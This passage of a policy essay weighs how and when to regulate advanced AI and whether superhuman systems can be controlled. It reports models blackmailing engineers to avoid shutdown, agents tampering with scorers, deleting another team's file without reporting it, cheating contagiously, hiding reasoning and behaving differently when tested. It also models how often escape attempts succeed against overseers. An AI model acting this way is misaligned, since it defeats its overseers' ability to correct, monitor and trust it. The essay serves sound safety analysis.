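An emergency order also works best when it tells people to stop doing something. It cannot produce trained examiners, a reliable test for dangerous abilities or chips with a new security feature. The second premise is therefore true of institutions and hardware, and probably of treaties, but not of the bare legal power to stop a company. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that the "relative speed of the technology" compared with governments kept her up at night.

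### Three forecasts

Three people who follow AI closely gave forecasts in November 2026 that bear on whether the danger will come first.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback | "A high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
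| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | A 20% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert; full automation most likely around 2040 |

Christiano was speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, as Forbes Australia reported. Patel's forecast comes from the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and Erdil's from a debate that Patel published.

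The forecasts are about different events. Christiano was predicting a catastrophe, while Patel was predicting an ability that people might or might not be able to control. Erdil's 2040 is a median, so he thinks full automation is as likely to come before that year as after it. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He then moved to an earlier date, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. After changing his forecast that much within a year, he could easily have to change it again.

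A law proposed in December 2026 would come into force in October 2028 if it moved as fast as New York's, and in March 2032 if it moved as fast as the EU's. The first date is close to when Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers, and the second is well after every date in the table except Erdil's 2040. Even Erdil, the most sceptical of the three, gives a 20% chance of something that would probably overwhelm present oversight in little more than two years. So the third premise is far from certain, but it is much too likely to ignore.

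Some dangers could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reports. The centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott.

### The cost of acting needlessly

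Acting early is a gamble, because a government might pay for controls that it turns out not to need. Let *p* be the probability that the danger arrives before slower controls would be ready, *B* the net benefit of having acted early if it does, and *C* the cost of having acted early if it does not. Acting early is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At a probability of 50%, the benefit has to be larger than the cost. At 20%, it has to be more than four times the cost, and at 5%, more than 19 times.

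By the earlier estimate, an office of 300 people to examine frontier models would cost about $375 million over five years. That is far less than $500 billion, an invented figure for what a long pause in training might cost the economy.

| Measure | Cost if needless | Benefit needed at 50% | At 20% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination office for five years | $375 million | $375 million | $1.5 billion | $7.1 billion |
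| Long pause in training | $500 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $9.5 trillion |

Christiano and Erdil could disagree widely about the probability and still both support the office. Its $7.1 billion cost is small compared with the damage a catastrophe would do, so the office would be good value even if the probability were only 5%, provided it had a reasonable chance of preventing one. Their disagreement matters much more for the pause. When a proposal is cheap, many arguments about when superintelligence will arrive therefore don't affect whether it is worth adopting.

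Hurried controls may also fail. If they worked only half the time, a working control would need to bring twice the benefit to justify the same cost. Besides money, *C* includes medicines delayed because researchers lacked a tool, and bad rules that prove hard to repeal.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why controls on technology are hard to time in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

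The gases known as CFCs illustrate both parts of this problem. Chemists developed them in the late 1920s as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. No regulator at the time could have known that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Scientists first suggested this in 1974, when manufacturers were already using CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioning all over the world.

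But governments did act, though late, when they agreed in 1987 to the Montreal Protocol. It phased the gases out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Governments succeeded partly because the damage was gradual and industry could develop substitutes. This is a counterexample to the fourth premise, but it gives little reason to expect late action to succeed against a danger that develops in days.

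Some controls on AI can be introduced later than others. A government can require incident reports or licences at any time, and would lose only the benefits of having them sooner. But it cannot recall an open-weight model after publication, and it would struggle to add a security feature to millions of chips that companies already own. Dependence on AI and the industry's political influence will probably grow too, making every control harder, though not impossible, to introduce.

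Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. He did not conclude that they should regulate everything early. For AI, his advice favours rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and thresholds that officials can change quickly. It also means being especially careful about irreversible steps by companies or governments.

### AI as normal technology

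Narayanan and Kapoor give a broader reason not to hurry. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which also argues for resilience, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without dramatic new measures.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI particularly slowly, partly because existing rules require them to be careful.

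Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A model may be very good at planning, but it can do only what people give it the access and authority to do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. If they are right, danger need not rise as fast as benchmark scores, and governments could learn from small failures as they went along.

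This is persuasive about hospitals and most offices, but much less so about AI companies, which have no outside customers to convince when they use their own models for research. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without being given access, and the November figures suggest that criminals adopt new tools quickly. The people overseeing these companies probably do not have the decades that society as a whole may have to adapt.

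Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on the probability of catastrophe, because nobody can estimate it reliably. They prefer policies that do reasonably well whichever forecast is right. The objection is fair, and it is a good reason to distrust any calculation whose conclusion changes when the probability moves from 4% to 6%. But the examination office seems worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, so the objection does not count against it.

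### Rules triggered by measured capability

One reply to the dilemma is to write the rule now but apply it only when a model shows a specified ability. A law might require a developer to admit inspectors and protect its model's weights against a foreign intelligence service if the model can carry out a month of AI research without help. Such rules are often called if-then commitments. Developers already make promises of this kind in their safety frameworks, and the US government's list of covered models depends on tests of hacking ability. This approach keeps *C* small because companies pay most of the cost only if the danger approaches.

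The trigger has to allow for the time it takes to put the control in place. If abilities double every *d* months and the control takes *m* months to prepare, then

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(*m* ÷ *d*).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents become too dangerous for present oversight when they can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The trigger would then have to be:

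| Time to prepare the control | If abilities double every 7 months | If they double every 4.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,800 hours | 1,700 hours |
| 12 months | 610 hours | 350 hours |
| 24 months | 190 hours | 63 hours |
| 63 months, as for the EU AI Act | 3.9 hours | 13 minutes |

If a control takes a month to prepare, governments can wait until the danger is close. If it takes two years, the WeirdML trend would have passed the trigger around June 2026. If it takes as long as the AI Act did, governments would have had to begin when agents could do only 13 minutes of work, and hardly anyone would have believed that such weak agents justified a law.

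Triggers also depend on good measurements. Osborne and Barez argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. A developer that wants to avoid a trigger has a reason to test half-heartedly, and models may behave differently when tested. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85% of AISI's runs that it was being tested.

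The law may also list the wrong abilities. In early December 2026, after advances in cryptography, the American government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, treats this as a warning that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered. A rule that covered only hacking and biological weapons might miss the next such ability.

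These weaknesses would be less serious if the law put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that could not show that its model was below the trigger would have to treat it as above the trigger. This would also give developers a reason to help improve the tests. But the rule would cover some harmless models, so the duties it imposed should be bearable for the few months a company might need to gather better evidence.

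### Building capacity first

The other common reply is to build the ability to regulate before deciding what to regulate. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, take roughly this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A low-regret policy is one a government would be glad to have adopted even if its forecast turned out to be wrong. Hiring examiners fits this description well, because they would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly, and finding them takes a long time.

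Britain has tried a version of this since 2023, when Sunak founded an institute and put off legislation until the government understood AI better. The institute has succeeded on its own terms, and few governments could have received a letter as well informed as the one de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham. But Burnham had little more legal power to act on it than Sunak would have had three years earlier. Building capacity first can become an excuse for doing nothing else if a government never decides how much understanding is enough.

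Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times. If agents' time horizons double every 4.8 months, they will grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit.

Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, after a 2016 exercise exposed gaps in the country's plans. A government unwilling to regulate frontier models now could still draft an emergency AI bill, let critics look for faults and rehearse using it with the developers. That would cost very little if the emergency never came. But the bill would not replace the examiners or the chip features, which no parliament can create in a week, so a government with limited time and money should start on those first.

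## Whether systems more capable than people can be controlled

Examiners, chip features and emergency laws would do little good if no amount of preparation could make superintelligence controllable. People can keep control of a machine that outperforms them at a particular task. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but anyone can close the program. The dispute is about whether people could control systems that would be better than them at nearly everything, including planning, persuasion and hacking, and that would act with little human direction.

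### Three positions

Some researchers believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible in principle. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) complains that people are working on the problem although nobody has shown that it can be solved. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He considers this inadequate because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake.

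Others think control is possible but nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might think of, so a single working design would refute it. He thought it more likely that a solution existed but nobody would find it in time than that no solution existed. AISI's warning to Burnham that no known method ensures intended behaviour is also compatible with this view.

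A third group expects ordinary engineering and institutions to be enough. It includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, and Yann LeCun. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun told the BBC that the question was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. Engineers had not yet invented the jet engine, but they later made it very reliable.

Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety seems too strict, although he is right that small risks add up. Suppose developers release 40 major models a year, as in the earlier estimate of how many examiners a regulator needs, and each has a chance *x* of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

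1 − (1 − *x*)⁴⁰⁰.

This is 33% if *x* is 0.1% and about 4% if *x* is 0.01%. Lowering it from 33% to about 4% would be very valuable, even though the risk would not be zero.

### The computability argument

The best-known attempt to prove that control is impossible is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. The paper relies on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936.

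Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that searches for an odd number divisible by two will never stop. Turing asked whether there could be a procedure, call it Halt, that correctly determines whether any program will finish on any input. If Halt existed, someone could write a program called Contrary that takes a program's code and uses Halt to find out whether that program would finish when given its own code as input. If Halt returns "finishes", Contrary runs forever, and if Halt returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, Halt's answer is wrong either way, so Halt cannot exist.

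Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Assume there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world so that this step can hurt nobody. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
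3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* finishes, and otherwise does not.
4. So anyone who applied Harm to HaltHarm would learn whether *T* finishes.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm could do the job of Halt. Since Halt cannot exist, neither can Harm.

They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program on data as complicated as the state of the world. They call a machine containable if some strategy would block it whenever it was going to harm people and let it run otherwise. Since no procedure can always tell whether a machine is going to harm people, they conclude that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

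The proof about Harm is sound, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a procedure that works for every program, but particular programs can still be easy to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can solve it, but the case of programs with five internal states has been solved. In 2016 the best known program of that size wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others were still unresolved. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur volunteers settled every remaining case and produced a computer-checked proof that no program of that size writes more symbols.

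A checker can also reject whatever it cannot verify. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that users want to run inside its core. It accepts a program only if it can establish beforehand that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory. It therefore rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite in a form it can check. People could likewise choose to build only AI systems whose behaviour they can check.

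Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting a superintelligence enough to check it, and rejected the idea. They think such a system would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change, because these problems require powerful sensors and an understanding of the whole world. This is an argument about what people would have to give up for control, rather than a proof that control is impossible.

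A rule requiring proof that a model will never harm anyone would currently forbid every frontier model in use, because nobody can prove that about a model with a trillion weights. Aguirre suggests a looser rule, under which developers would build what he calls Tool AI and would have to make each system as controllable as its abilities required. Tool AI may be very capable, but it never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A superhuman system for designing medicines might qualify if it could do little else.

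The practical obstacles to a harm checker are more serious than the theoretical one. A developer can get around Turing's result by stopping every program after a set time. But a checker would still need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has, and a way to predict how billions of people would react to what the system did.

### The argument from superior ability

Most people who doubt that superintelligence can be controlled do not rely on computability. Their argument is roughly this:

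1. People will build a system far more capable than themselves at nearly everything.
2. Some of its aims will conflict with theirs.
3. When aims conflict, the far more capable side gets its way.

The first premise is partly a forecast of what people will choose to do. Aguirre thinks companies are pursuing this combination of abilities because it would let them replace workers entirely, which tools would not let them do. If he is right, the premise will probably come true unless governments intervene to prevent it.

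A system's aims can conflict with people's even if it doesn't hate anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people tell a superintelligence to maximise happiness. It destroys all life on Earth and runs computer simulations of happy thoughts instead, because they are faster. Present models understand instructions much better than that, so such a crude misreading seems unlikely. Conflict is more likely to come from training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed. How often such conflicts arise, and how bad they are, depends on how well developers can shape a model's aims.

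The third premise is less obvious than it sounds, because the more capable side may start from a very weak position. Suppose a system makes repeated attempts to escape human control. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and when one fails, the overseers notice with probability *c* and shut the system down for good. The chance that it eventually escapes is

*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *c*).

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Overseers notice half of failures | Overseers notice a tenth of failures |
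|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% |

So people could keep control of a system cleverer than themselves, provided that most of its attempts to evade control failed and they acted on the first one they noticed. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden activity in June 2026 but let the test continue, so this calculation would treat the activity as unnoticed.

But greater ability would both raise *q* and lower *c*, and in that sense the premise is right. A very capable system might also wait to make any attempt until it was nearly sure to succeed, so the overseers would have no early failures to learn from. The premise therefore seems doubtful for systems somewhat better than people, and increasingly plausible as the gap grows.

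### Children, experts and states

Since nobody has met a superintelligence, people on every side argue from cases in which a weaker party deals with a stronger one.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child cannot easily tell a devoted manager from one who is pretending until the job is secure. The comparison makes developers look more helpless than they are in one respect, because they can train their candidates and test the same one thousands of times before using it. In other respects it understates the difficulty. Most adults feel some tenderness towards children, and a court would punish a manager who robbed one. The child will also grow up within ten years, whereas the gap between people and AI would probably widen.

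People often hire experts who know more than they do. Economists call the resulting difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a patient, depends on an agent, such as a surgeon, whose interests may differ and whose work the principal cannot judge. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the control of superintelligence in these terms, and Miotti calls it "the ultimate principal-agent problem". Patients manage fairly well because they can see results, ask another surgeon and sue.

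These remedies work less well on AI. The threat of a lawsuit deters a surgeon who values money and reputation, but a model may value neither. A second opinion is most useful when the second expert makes different mistakes. If two surgeons each independently miss a problem 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time. Two copies of one model might miss exactly the same problems, in which case the second opinion would add nothing. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, lists several conditions for a control problem, including that the AI has more power than the person who switched it on. Surgeons do not usually have more power than the hospitals and courts that oversee them.

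States are much more powerful than any citizen, and in many countries citizens still restrain them through elections, courts and a free press. This is probably the most encouraging comparison, since it suggests institutions can restrain something that no individual could. But a state needs the cooperation of its soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. A superintelligence that could run its own factories and data centres would not need that cooperation, and neither would the AI-equipped dictator whom Davidson and colleagues fear. Citizens have also failed quite often to restrain their states, as in dictatorships.

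In each of these cases the weaker party is safest when the stronger one cares about it or needs it. A superintelligence might need people for a while, but probably not forever, so people's long-term safety depends largely on whether training can make a system care about the right things.

### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of training would stop this behavior, and whether the improvement would carry over to situations the training had not covered.

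The researchers worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one set of experiments, they measured how often Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in three tests that gave it the chance. They then trained copies of it on different examples.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
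| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for resisting | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little until they included good reasons. In the last set of examples, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice in a chat, while in the tests the model has tools and must decide what to do itself. The examples still improved the model's behaviour in the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

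In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

Training on close copies of the tests was much less reliable, because it lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, so a regulator who saw only its blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

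Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that it had partly learned how a character called Claude behaves, and that when the character had another name, it fell back on how AIs behave in science fiction.

Models trained on the same examples of good behaviour can learn different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents that described different principles, then trained both on identical examples. The models could then apply different values in new situations. An inspector who read only the examples could not have known which values a model would learn from them.

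### Thinking that nobody can read

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This account is gloomier than that of Kutasov and colleagues but compatible with it, since they found methods that generalise well by trying many that did not.

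Lindsey's team works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it runs. The team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how models operate, but has turned to problems that might matter within 18 months, such as finding the causes of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the leading groups therefore no longer focus mainly on the research that might one day have let people verify a model's aims directly.

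Anthropic made the change partly because written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the calculation above, this would lower *c*, the chance that overseers notice a failed attempt. The team hopes to compensate by monitoring activations, the numbers a model computes internally. It is unknown how well this will work on a much more capable model.

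### How often agents cheat

A model that cheats only appears to do what its overseers asked, so cheating is a useful small-scale measure of failed control. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models and records the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them.

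The scenarios take place in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one run, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
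|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. The order near the top is uncertain, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but an error of that size could not explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

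Some of the most capable models here cheated least, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, so greater ability does not always make models harder to control. This supports people who expect ordinary engineering to work. The developers knew about the fault and could measure it, and some of them greatly reduced it.

Other tests are less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks in July cheated, and most would not admit it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that a newer model can be worse than its predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the best score in the table, usually suspected it was being tested when AISI evaluated it, so some of its good behaviour may depend on that suspicion.

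Gray Swan's figures also offer little evidence about how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which ran on six frontier models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

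In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A developer that tested one agent at a time could easily miss this pattern. The result also weakens the hope that agents will keep one another honest, as human experts sometimes do.

### From present models to more capable ones

These results show that training can change how a model behaves in new situations, which counts against the view that people cannot influence an AI's aims. Bad behaviour learned in training also carries over to new situations. Faisal reports Anthropic's finding in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

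The results cannot show that good behaviour would survive in a system able to overpower its overseers. In all of these tests, the researchers could recognise bad behaviour, and the model could gain little by deceiving them. They might not understand a far more capable system's plans well enough to mark them as good or bad. Nobody can safely give a system a real opportunity to take over to see whether it declines. A simulated opportunity is the best substitute, but a more capable model would be better at spotting the simulation. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on such decisions, including whether to evade human control, but warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

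One experiment tested whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label the answers to language tasks, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. With their best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5, which was much better than the weaker model but worse than GPT-4 would have done with correct labels. The method worked poorly for learning which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to alignment. The experiment also didn't test a system with aims of its own, which might exploit its supervisor's mistakes.

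The evidence so far best fits the view that systems more capable than people can be controlled, but that no one yet knows how. The impossibility proofs are too general to settle the question, and ordinary engineering has succeeded only with systems that people can still supervise.

### What each position implies for policy

Someone who believes control is impossible in principle should want a permanent prohibition of superintelligence, because more research would not help. Miotti also wants a prohibition, but bases it on the weaker claim that there is "no technical solution in sight", which would justify a ban only until somebody found a solution.

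If control is possible but unsolved, it makes more sense to let developers build a system once they have shown that they can control it. Aguirre would require extensive guarantees of controllability before anyone developed or deployed the most capable systems, with lighter rules for weaker and more specialised ones. As long as nobody can provide such guarantees for superintelligence, this would forbid the same projects as a ban. But a developer with good enough evidence could eventually get permission, so companies would have a reason to fund the research. Officials would also be under constant pressure to accept inadequate evidence.

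People who trust ordinary engineering can rely on ordinary regulation, such as product standards, audits, incident reports and liability for harm. This approach suits most present AI systems well, and the other two camps could accept it for those systems. It works by learning from failures, which is how jet engines became safe. Before regulators approve a new engine, its maker has to break off a fan blade at full speed on a test stand and show that the casing holds the pieces. Developers can run a similar test on a model that is too weak to escape from it, but with a superintelligence they would need to know before the test that they could contain it.
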